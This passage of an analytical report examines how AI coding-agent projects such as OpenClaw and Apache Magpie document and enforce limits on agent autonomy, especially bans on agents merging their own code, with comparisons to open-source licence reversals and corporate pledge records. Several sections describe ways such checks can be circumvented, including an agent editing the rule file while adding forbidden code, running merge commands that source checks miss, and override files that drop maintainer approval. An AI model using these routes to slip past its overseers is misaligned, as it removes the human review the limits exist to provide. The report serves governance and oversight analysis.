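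If a team decides to use a particular database, a single code fragment that connects to it is good evidence that the team followed the decision. But a team complies with ADR 14 by not writing certain code. Suppose none of a project's 2,000 code fragments can merge a pull request. The search would return the five that most resemble the record, perhaps ones that open pull requests or request reviews. These fragments would contain no trace of a ban, so under its instructions Marco-o1 might well answer "not compliant" even though the team had fully complied. An answer of "compliant" would have no evidence behind it about the other 1,995 fragments.

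The method should be better at detecting a breach, because the search would have a good chance of finding code that merges pull requests, which would closely resemble ADR 14.

This asymmetry applies to any ban, and it is easy to state formally. Let A and B be two sets of program components, and let dep(a, b) mean that component a depends on component b. A team breaks the rule "A cannot depend on B" if

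∃a ∈ A, ∃b ∈ B such that dep(a, b)

One such pair proves a breach, but proving compliance requires showing that no such pair exists. A reader can't show that from five fragments. An ordinary program can list every dependency visible in the source code, so it can prove compliance at least for those.

### Checks that can confirm an absence

Pinto, Terra and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing an Architectural Conformance Process in Continuous Integration*, built a tool that checks code against design rules whenever a programmer submits it. If the code breaks a rule, the tool can refuse to merge it. They tried the tool with a three-person team that was moving an existing Java web application to a new code base. Over six releases in 2015, the team introduced 44 rules, nearly all of them prohibitions, and the tool found 42 violations. Pinto and colleagues report that the team always fixed these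 before the next release, usually on the same day. In one round, however, the recorded correction was to remove a rule the team had come to think was wrong. The sixth release had no violations, and a developer said that earlier warnings had taught the team what to avoid.

The trial had no comparison team, so it can't show how many violations the programmers would have fixed anyway. But Pinto and colleagues cite a family of measuring devices whose software had accumulated almost 5,000 violations after three years without such tools.

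The best evidence that checks reduce drift comes from *Constructive architecture compliance checking* (Knodel, Muthig and Rost, 2008), which reports an experiment with six development teams. Three of the teams got live feedback whenever a change broke the intended structure, and they introduced about 60 percent fewer structural violations than the other three. The effect is large, but with so few teams, a couple of unusually careful programmers could account for part of it.

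Feedback may work less well on programmers who have a reason to ignore it. *Ultimate Architecture Enforcement* (2013) gives this as the reason for using a stricter system on a code base of more than 50 Java applications. The server checked each change before accepting it and rejected any that broke a rule. The programmer got an explanation, and the architecture team got a notice so that it could follow up. The report describes the system as a success.

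Automated checks cover only some decisions. In the master's thesis *Architectural Decision Enforcement*, Schellander (2026) tried to turn the 17 architecture decision records (ADRs) of one open-source project into automatic checks. Nine could be converted, producing 44 checks. Explicit prohibitions about code structure were among the easiest to convert. Schellander's tool could not check decisions about how people work, because they leave no trace in the source code.

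ADR 14 is partly about code and partly about how people work. A dependency rule could forbid the agent's program from calling the function that merges pull requests. But an agent that can run commands might write a merge command while it works, and checking the source code wouldn't find it. Removing merge permission from the agent's account would block that command too, provided the agent can't get someone else's login. The project could also require a named maintainer to approve every change to the main branch. This would enforce the second half of ADR 14, but it wouldn't ensure that the maintainer reads each change carefully.

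An administrator can usually loosen permissions or remove required reviewers in a minute. These settings also tend to be kept outside the project's version history, so outsiders may not notice the change. Neither Pinto and colleagues nor Knodel and colleagues tested either measure, so the case for them rests on how they work, not on measured results.

A check is also easier to remove when nobody remembers its purpose. Schellander points out that existing tools keep their rules apart from the ADRs that explain them, so a developer who sees a check fail can't tell which decision it protects. Schellander proposes storing each rule beside its record. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, would instead put constraints and rejected options in commit messages, the notes programmers attach to each saved change. Coding agents would read these notes before editing a file. Stetsenko hasn't tested this but suggests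 comparing two teams over six months. The notes might keep an agent from breaking a rule it didn't know about, but they wouldn't block an agent that ignored them.

Anyone who controls the rules can still get around a blocking check. When a change edits the rule file, Pinto's tool checks the project against the new rules. A programmer could delete a prohibition and add the forbidden code in the same change, and the tool would accept both. A coding agent with permission to edit the file could do the same, unless the project requires someone else to approve rule changes.

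## What happens when an open-source agent project writes down what it will not build?

OpenClaw and Apache Magpie are open-source projects that have each published a list of things they won't build. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Magpie is a framework for agents that help maintainers sort bug reports, review pull requests and draft fixes. OpenClaw's maintainers can change their list with an ordinary edit, while changes to Magpie's list need a vote that any member of its governing committee can veto.

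### OpenClaw's list

OpenClaw (2026) published its list on 17 February 2026, in a vision document kept with the code, under the heading "What We Will Not Merge (For Now)". Copies of the repository's history show five entries at 17:38 and seven by 23:40. The document ends with the caveat that the list is "a roadmap guardrail, not a law of physics", and that strong user demand and strong technical rationale can change it. The document doesn't define "strong" or name who decides.

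Five of the entries mainly spare the maintainers work. They turn away:

- new built-in skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) that could live on ClawHub, the project's public catalogue
- full translations of the documentation
- most integrations with commercial services
- wrappers around chat channels that OpenClaw already supports
- built-in support for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, where a separate program already provides it

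Only the remaining two entries have much to do with autonomy. They exclude agent hierarchies "as a default architecture" and heavy orchestration layers that duplicate existing tools.

By 28 May, OpenClaw had rewritten the MCP entry and left the other six unchanged. MCP is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. In February, the project preferred to leave MCP support to a separate program, mcporter, which kept OpenClaw's own core small and stable. By May, the vision document described MCP as something OpenClaw itself supports, and the entry excluded only MCP work that duplicates an existing route without good reason. OpenClaw's manual page *MCP* describes built-in commands for sharing OpenClaw's conversations with other programs and for managing the outside servers it connects to. Within 100 days, OpenClaw had built roughly what it had said it wouldn't.

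OpenClaw had written "for now", so changing the entry didn't break a promise. Readers can see that the entry changed, but the revised document gives no reason, so they can't tell whether the demand was strong or the rationale good.

### From option to default

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. In a hierarchy, sub-agents start their own sub-agents. In OpenClaw, each agent reports to the agent that started it and sees only the reports of those directly below it. The person who set the task normally reads only the final answer, so each extra level adds more unsupervised work.

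OpenClaw had released nesting as an option shortly before it ruled out hierarchies as a default. According to AI Tools Aggregator's *OpenClaw v2026.2.15 Released* (16 February 2026), the new version let users choose how many levels of sub-agents to allow. The non-goal therefore excluded a step that the project had just decided not to take, which made it an easy promise to make at the time. One fan site, OpenClaw Report, summed up the policy as "One agent, one computer, one human," which was already wrong for anyone who had changed the setting.

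The default changed later in the year:

| 2026 | Sub-agents starting their own sub-agents | Swarm, a feature for running many sub-agents from one script |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Off by default, available as a setting | Not in the sub-agent manual |
| 21 July | Off by default, available as a setting | Experimental, off by default |
| September | On by default, down to a fifth level | On by default |

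In May, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* described nesting as an "orchestrator pattern" that users had to switch on. By September, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* listed "orchestrator" as the default role for every sub-agent on the first four levels. Each agent can have five active children by default, so a single main agent could in theory have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active descendants, compared with five under the May defaults, although a separate cap lets only eight run at once.

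Whether the September default contradicts the February entry depends on what "default architecture" means. OpenClaw could fairly argue that the default only permits nesting, and that the main agent can still do a task alone. OpenClaw's *Swarm* even discourages nesting within a swarm, because the feature's limits and progress displays assume a flat group. But someone who read the entry in February would hardly have expected that every new installation would soon allow five levels of delegation. The entry still stood on 28 May, and it is unclear whether OpenClaw amended it before changing the default. The entry didn't stop nesting from becoming the default within about seven months.

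The entry might have delayed the change, since OpenClaw kept nesting off by default for at least five months after ruling it out, even though some users wanted hierarchies. In *AI Agent Hierarchy Management*, linou518, a developer who ran more than 20 agents in OpenClaw, reported that a flat structure didn't scale and described putting one manager agent in charge of six specialists. But OpenClaw had another reason to wait, because every sub-agent makes its own model calls and adds to the user's bill.

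OpenClaw has kept slightly better to its refusal of heavy orchestration layers. Swarm has no workflow language of its own, and users direct it with ordinary JavaScript or TypeScript. In July, OpenClaw said that saved workflow definitions and a special language for them were not part of its current direction. This is consistent with the non-goal, but programmers who dislike such layers would have designed Swarm this way even if the project had never written the non-goal down.

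Swarm also has a limit on autonomy that isn't on the list. Its child agents can't ask a person for approval, so OpenClaw denies any action that would need it.

### Magpie's "never"

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, established Magpie in June 2026. The project has published twenty numbered principles, and earlier ones outrank later ones when they conflict. It states in principle 7 that "The agent never performs a merge of its own work". The agent also may not unilaterally turn on automatic merging for its own work. In an introduction for new users, the project promises more broadly that Magpie never merges, pushes code, sends mail or changes a label unless a maintainer has confirmed the action.

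Principle 7, "The human is always in the loop, until they choose otherwise", makes an exception to these promises by allowing a narrow autonomous mode. A project must opt in separately for each class of change. Apache Magpie's mission statement limits automatic merging to "objectively boring" changes, such as formatting, broken links and updates to approved dependencies. Security changes never qualify, and a person must always sign off on messages that people would take to be from a maintainer.

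Apache Magpie plans to keep automatic merging off until its other modes have run for two quarters and contributor surveys suggest that projects are healthier, "not just faster". In its evaluation guide, the project asks for at least two release cycles or six months of evidence, whichever is longer, before anyone concludes that a mode is ready for promotion.

A flat "never" is hard to reconcile with a planned mode for fixing and merging, especially since the foundation's board included "narrowly-scoped fix-and-merge automation" in Magpie's founding purpose. The two could be compatible if a person switches on automatic merging for a class of changes in advance, and each change then merges only if it passes a fixed check. The agent would write the fix but not decide to merge it. Magpie's rule that the stricter reading of a principle prevails would favour this interpretation. But nobody would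 look at the individual change before it took effect.

### How Magpie changes a principle

Magpie's amendment rule has these steps:

1. Anyone may open a pull request that edits the principles. The proposal also goes to a public mailing list and to the private list of the project management committee, which governs the project.
2. The committee holds a vote, which stays open for at least 72 hours.
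3. At least three committee members must vote in favour, and silence doesn't count as consent.
4. Any committee member can veto the amendment by giving a technical justification. A valid veto holds until the proposer answers the objection or the member withdraws it.
5. Someone records the result on the public list and links to it from the change, which can then take effect.

Corrections of typos and broken links need no vote. Adding, removing or reordering principles does, and so does any edit that changes their meaning.

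The three-vote threshold is low, since the committee had 22 members in August and three could amend principle 7 if the other 19 said nothing. Seventy-two hours is also short, as a vote that opened on a Friday evening could close on Monday evening. Most of the protection comes from the veto, because one attentive opponent can hold up a change indefinitely. In the model from earlier in this report, the cost of open amendment, A, is high as long as at least one of the 22 members cares enough to object. Magpie planned a committee with members from at least three organisations and no employer holding a majority, so a company that wanted agents to merge their own work would have trouble avoiding a veto.

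The requirement that a veto have a technical justification is a weak point. A member might veto self-merging agents for fear that they would damage trust between contributors, an objection that is more social than technical. The principles include no rule for who decides whether such a veto is valid.

Magpie also protects the principles between amendments. Any committer (anyone with the right to change the code) can block a change that violates a principle, even if the change passes every test. The committer must explain the violation in the public discussion. The block ends when the author fixes the change, an amendment passes, or the committee agrees that there was no violation. If the committee can't agree, it holds a formal vote. A team's architecture decision record normally has no such protection.

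The project tightened these rules while drafting them. An early version, on which andreahlert commented, let any committer block a change, with no mention of an explanation, and treated amendments like votes on a release. Apache projects normally allow vetoes on code changes but not on releases. Magpie adopted the procedure for code changes, which made it clear that amendments can be vetoed.

### Has anyone used the rule?

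The project may have amended its principles once. In a later draft, on which justinmclean commented, principle 1 was about privacy and security. Principle 1 is now about prompt fatigue, and security comes second. The present rule would require a vote on this addition and reordering, but the project may have made the change before the rule took effect. The project's August report to the foundation's board, in Apache Software Foundation's *Magpie* (2026), mentions no vetoes or blocks.

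The same report does describe a restriction that it calls a deliberate slowdown. Magpie's maintainers had been merging their own changes without review, but they stopped after the first release, on 18 July. GitHub's branch protection, a setting that blocks unapproved changes, now enforces the new practice.

The report attributes the slowdown to the project's wish to involve more people, because two people were writing a large share of the code. Principle 12 forbids releasing code that didn't pass through a reviewed pull request, but if it already had its present wording in July, the first release probably broke it. The maintainers did accept a slowdown, but there is little sign that a published promise made them do so.

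The record is too short to show whether principle 7 has any effect. The two quarters that must pass before automatic merging, counted from the first release, won't end until January 2027. Magpie's maintainers planned to wait anyway, so they give up little until then. A better test will come if a project that uses Magpie asks for more automation than the principles allow and a committer objects.

### Why too many approvals are a danger

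Magpie ranks excessive prompts above security as a concern because its security rules depend on people reading the prompts. Each unnecessary request uses up a maintainer's attention, until they approve the hundredth "as reflexively as the first". Feng and colleagues worried about this kind of rubber-stamping.

Suppose an agent sorts 40 bug reports, reading three files for each and then adding a label. If it asks before every step, the maintainer gets 160 requests, 120 of them just to read files. Under principle 1, the agent wouldn't ask about ordinary reads. For changes, it should show the exact command and what it will affect. It could also combine the 40 labels into one clearly limited operation and ask once. The maintainer would then have only one request to read carefully, though a mistake in it could affect 40 reports.

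The project also has a more practical reason to want fewer prompts. Its August report lists frequent interruptions as one of two main obstacles to adoption, and notes that command-line agents are moving towards approving actions by default. Magpie plans to follow them while adding another layer of security. Fewer prompts may well make the remaining ones more effective, but they also let the agent do more without asking. Magpie can make that change without changing the word "never" in principle 7.

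### Letting the agent merge its own fix

Suppose a contributor to each project proposes that its agent should merge its own bug fixes once the tests pass.

OpenClaw's list doesn't rule out the feature, because none of the seven entries mentions merging or human approval. The contributor would open a pull request that covers only this feature and, ideally, changes fewer than about 5,000 lines. The maintainers would probably ask why it couldn't be a plugin or a skill. If it could, the contributor could publish it outside the core program, and the maintainers wouldn't have to accept it into their code.

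Suppose OpenClaw had an eighth non-goal, "agents that merge their own code". The contributor could propose deleting it and point to user demand. The vision document requires no waiting period or minimum number of votes and gives nobody a veto, so a maintainer with merge rights could accept the edit the same day. OpenClaw could add rules for such changes now that, according to Amplifying's *OpenClaw*, a nonprofit foundation runs the project.

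At Magpie, a committer could block the feature by explaining that it violates principle 7. The contributor could then change the proposal so that a maintainer merges each fix, which would end the dispute. If the contributor insisted that the feature complied, the committee would have to decide whether it did.

The committee's remaining option would be to amend principle 7, which would take at least three votes in favour and no valid veto. Principle 5 would still limit automatic merges to narrow, reversible classes of change and require evidence from less risky uses first, and it would outrank the amended principle because it comes earlier. Principle 8 would also require evidence from contributors and reviewers. The committee would have to amend principles 5 and 8 as well or wait for the evidence.

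The procedure gives a single opponent a great deal of power. However, all the amendments could go to a vote together, and if no committee member objected, Magpie could remove the whole set of limits in three days.

### Plugins, settings and downstream users

When a project refuses to merge a feature into its core program, other people can still build it. OpenClaw encourages this with a policy that optional features should usually be plugins. By May it was also inviting contributors to extend the plugin system when a useful feature couldn't yet work as a plugin. The policy keeps the core small, but it may make excluded features easier to build outside it.

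Other developers have already built what the list excludes. A plugin on OpenClaw's own hub puts a central orchestrator in charge of specialist agents, and its developer describes it as a "drop-in upgrade from the default single-agent shape". *Claude Swarm*, a skill on ClawHub, runs several coding agents in parallel and takes a job from planning through review to integrating and shipping the code, with approval points along the way. Neither makes hierarchies the default for everyone, so OpenClaw can host both without contradicting its list, but the list doesn't limit users who install them.

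OpenClaw's users can also undo a cautious default, as users of GitHub's Agentic Workflows can, and OpenClaw's agents can help them do it. According to OpenClaw's release notes, an agent can request a change to the program's configuration or plugins, which the operator approves or denies from a chat. An operator who has stopped reading such requests could approve one that loosens a limit without noticing.

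The project can also change a default for everyone at once. *v2026.9.2*, OpenClaw's notes for a release that combined 1,245 pull requests, warns people who share an installation that agents with certain tools can now read other agents' conversations unless someone narrows their access. Those conversations can include other users' transcripts. OpenClaw announced the change, but people who skipped the notes still got the new behaviour.

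The widest gap is in the projects that adopt Magpie, because its principles bind them only as far as they use the framework unmodified. An adopter can write an override file to add or skip steps. Apache Magpie's *Agentic overrides* explains that the agent consults this file before it follows the standard instructions. An adopter could try to use an override to remove the maintainer's approval before a merge, without a vote at Magpie or a fork (an independent copy of the project).

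Magpie does exempt one principle from override files. Under Principle 0, agents must never take instructions from outside material such as emails and comments, and no document can override this while the agent is running. Principle 7 has no such clause. An adopter that removes the approval step has to save its override file in its own repository, so anyone who can read that repository can find out. People who read only Magpie's website would still see a promise that the agent never merges its own work.

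## Who can hold an open-source project to its word?

Agent projects are too new to have much of a record of keeping their promises, but companies that own open-source software have a longer one. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program, even to compete with the company that wrote it. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects whose owners had moved them to more restrictive licences since 2018, usually under pressure from investors. Some of those owners had publicly promised never to change their licences.

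### Elastic and Redis

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data. Its founder wrote in Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), "We will remain an open source company." That April the company added that it had not changed the licence of its existing open-source code, "and we never will". AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* quotes this sentence and reports that Elastic later added a footnote to it saying "circumstances have changed". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was selling Elasticsearch as an online service, so it had good reason to embarrass Elastic.

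Elastic announced the licence change in January 2021. Its founder said in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that cloud companies were selling the software without contributing to it, and that the new licences would restrict this. AWS announced a fork the following week and launched it in April as OpenSearch.

In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL, an open-source licence under which anyone who runs a modified version as an online service must publish the changes. The founder, Shay Banon, wrote that Elastic had known in 2021 that there would be a fork, and that "while it was painful, it worked", because Amazon was now invested in its own version. Banon made the decision and has reason to defend it, but his account fits what Elastic had said it wanted. If he is right, the threat of a fork couldn't have deterred Elastic, because a fork would move Amazon, its biggest rival, onto separate software.

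Redis, a company named after its database, promised in August 2018 that the database's licence "will always remain BSD", a permissive licence with very few conditions. In the same post, Redis (2018) complained that cloud providers were making hundreds of millions of dollars from code they hadn't developed, so it already had a motive to break the promise. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, warned that year that the assurance might not be "ironclad". Some outside programmers had signed a contributor licence agreement, which gives a company rights over the code people send it, and this might allow Redis or a future buyer to change the licence.

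Redis kept its promise for five and a half years and put stricter licences on its newer add-ons instead. The promise may have restrained it, but the goodwill that an open licence earned while the company was growing may have too, and that goodwill would have been worth keeping without any promise.

On 20 March 2024 Redis (2024) dropped the BSD licence for all future versions. Eight days later the Linux Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced a fork called Valkey. Redis could not prevent the fork because it had already given everyone the right to use and modify the older versions. It acknowledged that the licence change was not retroactive.

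Redis added the AGPL as a licence option in May 2025. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) called the 2024 licence change a success because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork. He admitted that the change had also hurt relations with the community. Redis had dropped the AGPL from its add-ons in 2018, partly because that licence doesn't stop cloud providers from selling the software as a service. It went back to the AGPL once the biggest providers had left. Redis is open source again as a result, but not under the BSD licence that the company had promised to keep.

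### HashiCorp

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and other computing infrastructure from written descriptions. The company made its promise while asking outside programmers to sign a contributor agreement. HashiCorp's *Introducing a CLA to Open Source Contributions* commits the company to a "true Free and Open Source software license" and disclaims any interest in "exotic licensing schemes". In *Potential legal issue*, a reader's comment on LWN, proski (2023) writes that the agreement began with its purpose, which was to keep HashiCorp's projects under open licences. But Foster points out that some agreements of this type allow an owner to change a licence without contributors' consent. HashiCorp's contributors may therefore have given up their veto over licence changes by signing the agreement.

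On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp (2023) moved future releases of Terraform and its other main products to the Business Source License, which limits commercial use by competitors. A group of users asked it to reconsider. According to OpenTofu, the project they later founded, they forked Terraform because HashiCorp hadn't replied by 25 August. The Linux Foundation (2023) adopted the fork in September. HashiCorp's chief executive called this "tragic for open source innovation", quoted in The Stack's *HashiCorp CEO predicts OSS-free Silicon Valley unless the open source model evolves*.

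OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, said that over 100 companies and 400 individuals had pledged time and resources to its cause. In the fork's first year, 31 people at 11 organisations made five or more commits, and employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new lines. None of the 31 had worked on Terraform before. HashiCorp seems not to have returned Terraform to an open-source licence. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) lists partial returns by Elastic and Redis but none for Terraform.

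### Unity

Unity sells an engine for making video games. The engine isn't open source, so its users can't fork it. But Unity used to publish its terms of service in a public GitHub repository, where developers could see every change, and one clause let them stay on the terms that came with their version of the engine.

Unity then took the repository down. GamerBraves reports that the last archived copy dates from July 2022. In *Unity removed terms of service from Github because "views were so low"*, Kerr (2023) reports that a Unity representative later gave low views as the reason for the removal. A spokesperson added that the terms had always been available on Unity's website. Unity also deleted the clause about older versions. On 12 September 2023, Unity (2023) announced that from January it would charge developers a fee based on how often people installed their games.

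Developers were furious. Mega Crit, the studio behind *Slay the Spire*, called the fee retroactive and "a violation of trust", and said it would move its next game to another engine. Game World Observer reports that Mega Crit also pointed to a Reddit post about the missing repository. Removing the repository hid very little, because web archives held copies, and it gave angry customers a second grievance.

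Unity apologised within five days. Five days later, it limited the fee to developers who moved to the next version of the engine and promised that everyone else could stay on their existing terms (Engadget, *Bowing to pressure, Unity announces the terms of its surrender*, 2023). It then wrote this promise into the terms and posted them on GitHub again. Unity cancelled the fee in September 2024 and removed it from the terms the following month (Unity, 2024).

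### What breaking the promise cost

Foster's figures show that a licence change can drive away outside programmers only if a project already has some. The table counts people who didn't work for the owner and who made at least ten commits to Elasticsearch, or at least five to Terraform or Redis.

| Project | Regular outside contributors in the year before | Their share of all commits | Regular outside contributors afterwards |
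|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 | 1% | 2 (first year) |
| Terraform | 2 | 1% | 2 (first year) |
| Redis | 12 | 54% | 0 (first six months) |

Redis lost people who had been making more than half of its commits, and most of them went to Valkey. Several Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, also replaced Redis with Valkey. Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025) suggests that losing this free exposure contributed to the company's decision to return to an open licence. Redis did so after 13 months and Elastic after three and a half years, as one would expect if these losses mattered. But there are only three cases, and both companies said they had got what they wanted, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

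The licence changes don't seem to have driven many customers away. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) found that revenue at Elastic, HashiCorp and two other public companies grew at much the same rate after the change as before. The sample is only four companies, three of them RedMonk's clients, and nobody knows how they would have done under their old licences. Still, if many customers had left, revenue would probably have shown it.

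Unity backed down much faster because its fee affected its own customers, who could choose another engine for their next game. Elastic's and Redis's new licences mainly affected competitors, and both companies assured ordinary users that nothing would change for them. A developer that drops a limit on its agent faces less pressure than any of these companies, because many of its customers will welcome the new feature.

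The threat of a fork is also less reliable than these cases suggest. Foster found only five lasting forks among roughly 18 projects that had changed licence, counting one each for Elastic's Kibana and HashiCorp's Vault. MongoDB, whose licence change in 2018 started the trend, was never forked in this way. A lasting fork needs maintainers for years, and most of those in the cases above worked for companies whose business depended on the software.

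### Promises that members control

Debian, a version of Linux made by volunteers, lets its voting members, rather than an owner, decide whether to change its central promise. In its Social Contract, adopted in 1997, the project promises that Debian will remain entirely free software, meaning that anyone may use, study, change and share it. Under Debian's constitution, voters who prefer an amendment must outnumber those who prefer the existing text by at least three to one, so if 400 members vote, 101 opponents can block it.

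The Social Contract has constrained Debian even when following it was inconvenient. In 2004 the members tightened its wording, then realised that their next release contained manuals and firmware (the software inside hardware components) that broke the new text. They voted to postpone the change until the release was out, rather than ignore the contract or quietly reinterpret it. For years afterwards, Debian's official installer left out proprietary firmware, even though many laptops couldn't use Wi-Fi without it. Members amended the contract in 2022 to let the installer include it.

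Even before the vote, determined users could get the firmware that the official installer left out, because Debian developers had been publishing unofficial installers that included it.

Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp could each abandon the promise they had made, so the only deterrent to amending it openly was the reaction that followed. Debian's rule makes a change harder to make in the first place, and Magpie's veto does the same for its principles on agents. A company could copy the idea. *HashiCorp switching to BSL shows a need for open charter companies*, by the investment firm Open Core Ventures, proposes that companies legally commit to an open licence in a charter. The firm expects that this would separate companies that mean to stay open from those that want to keep their options. It might, but founders who hope to raise money from investors have an obvious reason not to sign.

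### Why forks don't enforce restraint

Developers can enforce a promise of openness by forking the project, because an open licence can't be withdrawn from code that people already have. When Redis stopped releasing new versions under an open licence, Valkey's developers built on Redis 7.2.4, the last open version, so users could still have an open alternative regardless of Redis's later decisions.

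Suppose the owner of an open-source agent has promised that the agent will never merge its own code. Anyone may copy the program, add a merge command and publish the result. The owner has kept its promise, but an agent that merges its own code exists anyway. The same right to copy that protected Redis's users when the company changed its mind also lets other people remove the limit. David Wheeler's list of common reasons for forking, which Foster quotes, includes complaints that a project accepts changes too slowly and that its technical direction is wrong, and refusing a feature could prompt either one.

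This happened to Debian, whose supermajority rule did not bind Canonical, the company that builds Ubuntu from Debian's software. Ubuntu has offered proprietary drivers since its first release in 2004, and it became one of the most widely used versions of Linux.

Forks that remove a restraint also take less work to maintain than forks that preserve a freedom. OpenTofu's developers have to write their own improvements because HashiCorp's new licence restricts them from copying its new code. A fork that only adds a merge command can keep copying everything the original project publishes, as Ubuntu does with Debian's packages, so the fork's developers need to maintain only the part that differs. For a small program like the chrisleekr bot, that could mean deleting one automatic check and adding a few lines. Often nobody needs a fork, since a plugin can add what the owner refused, as plugins for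 OpenClaw have done.

Forks can still help people who want the restraint for themselves. If the owner adds self-merging, a cautious team can continue from the last version without it. But this protects only the team's own project. Running a careful agent doesn't stop other people's agents from sending a maintainer unreviewed pull requests.

A developer could try to close this gap by writing the restraint into the licence, so that nobody may distribute a version that merges its own code. Redis and HashiCorp adopted new licences that restrict what others can do with their programs, but neither counts as open source under the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences. A licence that banned self-merging would very likely fail to meet that definition too, so the developer would have to choose between keeping the project open source and having an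 enforceable limit.

### Do most users stay with the original?

A fork matters less if hardly anybody uses it. The original owner normally keeps the name, the website, the default download and the most experienced programmers. Redis's 2024 rules forbid other companies from using "Redis" in the names of their products, and OpenSearch, Valkey and OpenTofu all had to establish new names. A trademark also lets users tell from a fork's different name that the original owner's limits don't apply to it.

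Elastic's download figures suggest that defaults strongly influence which version of a program people use. From 2018 the company offered two free versions of Elasticsearch, a default one with extra features under a more restrictive licence and another with only open-source code. By 2021 more than 90 percent of new downloads were of the default version. Some of those users wanted the extra features, so habit alone doesn't explain the figure, but most users evidently weren't choosing by licence.

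Defaults can also help a fork when someone other than the project's owner controls them. AWS said it would move its hosted search service to its own fork, OpenSearch, and provide a seamless upgrade path, so customers could end up on the fork without looking for it. The Linux distributions that replaced Redis with Valkey did something similar. A cloud company that offered a modified agent as a service could likewise remove a limit for thousands of customers at once.

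The data on how many users move are poor. Foster used GitHub stars, a kind of bookmark, and copies of the code as a rough proxy for use. By March 2026 people were using both the originals and the forks. The relicensed projects had lost some users, more to OpenTofu and Valkey than to OpenSearch. Valkey had 20,700 stars and over 700 contributors after about a year, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*. But anyone can star a project without using it, and a company that runs a program on 10,000 servers may never star it. Foster suggested in 2024 that researchers compare the user bases directly, "if such data could be obtained".

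In at least one older case, nearly everyone moved to a fork. After XFree86, a program that displayed graphics on Linux, changed its licence in 2004, the companies and developers who relied on it endorsed a fork called X.org, and the original project was abandoned. That dispute was over openness, which gave them all the same reason to leave. Refusing a feature will usually divide users, since many won't want it, so most would probably stay with the original.

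How reassuring this is depends on the purpose of the promise. If an agent's owner wants to protect its own users from careless merges, the limit still protects most of them even if 5 percent leave for a fork. If the purpose is to keep self-merging agents out of circulation, those 5 percent matter more, because they are the users most likely to run one.

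## How often do companies keep public pledges?

Elastic, Redis and Unity attracted attention because they went back on their pledges, so their cases can't show how often companies do this. To estimate a rate, researchers have followed groups of companies that made similar pledges. Most of those pledges were promises to do something, such as test a model or cut emissions, whereas a public non-goal is a promise not to do something.

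### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following July. The companies promised, for example, to search their models for dangerous flaws, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to mark AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them.

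*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

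The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public document, so a company could score zero even if it protected its weights well. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail.

The 53 percent figure is therefore not a rate of compliance, and the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

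The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound. Half of the companies earned their points because they made no models that produce either. The eight that made such models still averaged 84 percent. A scorecard for non-goals would have the same problem with promises that companies can keep without changing what they do.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models. The companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Von Stein raised the same concern about treaties. The study has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show whether signing changed what they did.

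### Emissions targets for 2020

A numerical target with an end date should be easier to check. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms that had pledged to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The data came from companies' own climate reports to CDP. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

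| Outcome | How the researchers defined it | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | The firm reported reaching the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | The firm reported a final result that fell short | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | The firm stopped reporting on the target without having met it | 320 | 31% |

Finnair is one of the firms whose target disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline didn't mention the target in its financial statements when 2020 arrived, and had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

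Some firms dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues could work out the results for firms that had promised a fixed cut in total emissions, and 63 percent of those that dropped the target would have missed it. If the same share held for all 320 firms that dropped targets, about 28 percent of the firms in the study missed their targets, rather than 8 percent. The pandemic explains few of the dropped targets, because only 15 percent of them disappeared in 2020.

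The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that had missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, all at firms that had admitted them. Missing a target had no significant effect on a firm's share price, environmental ratings or media sentiment, or on the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. But announcing a target had improved both ratings and media sentiment.

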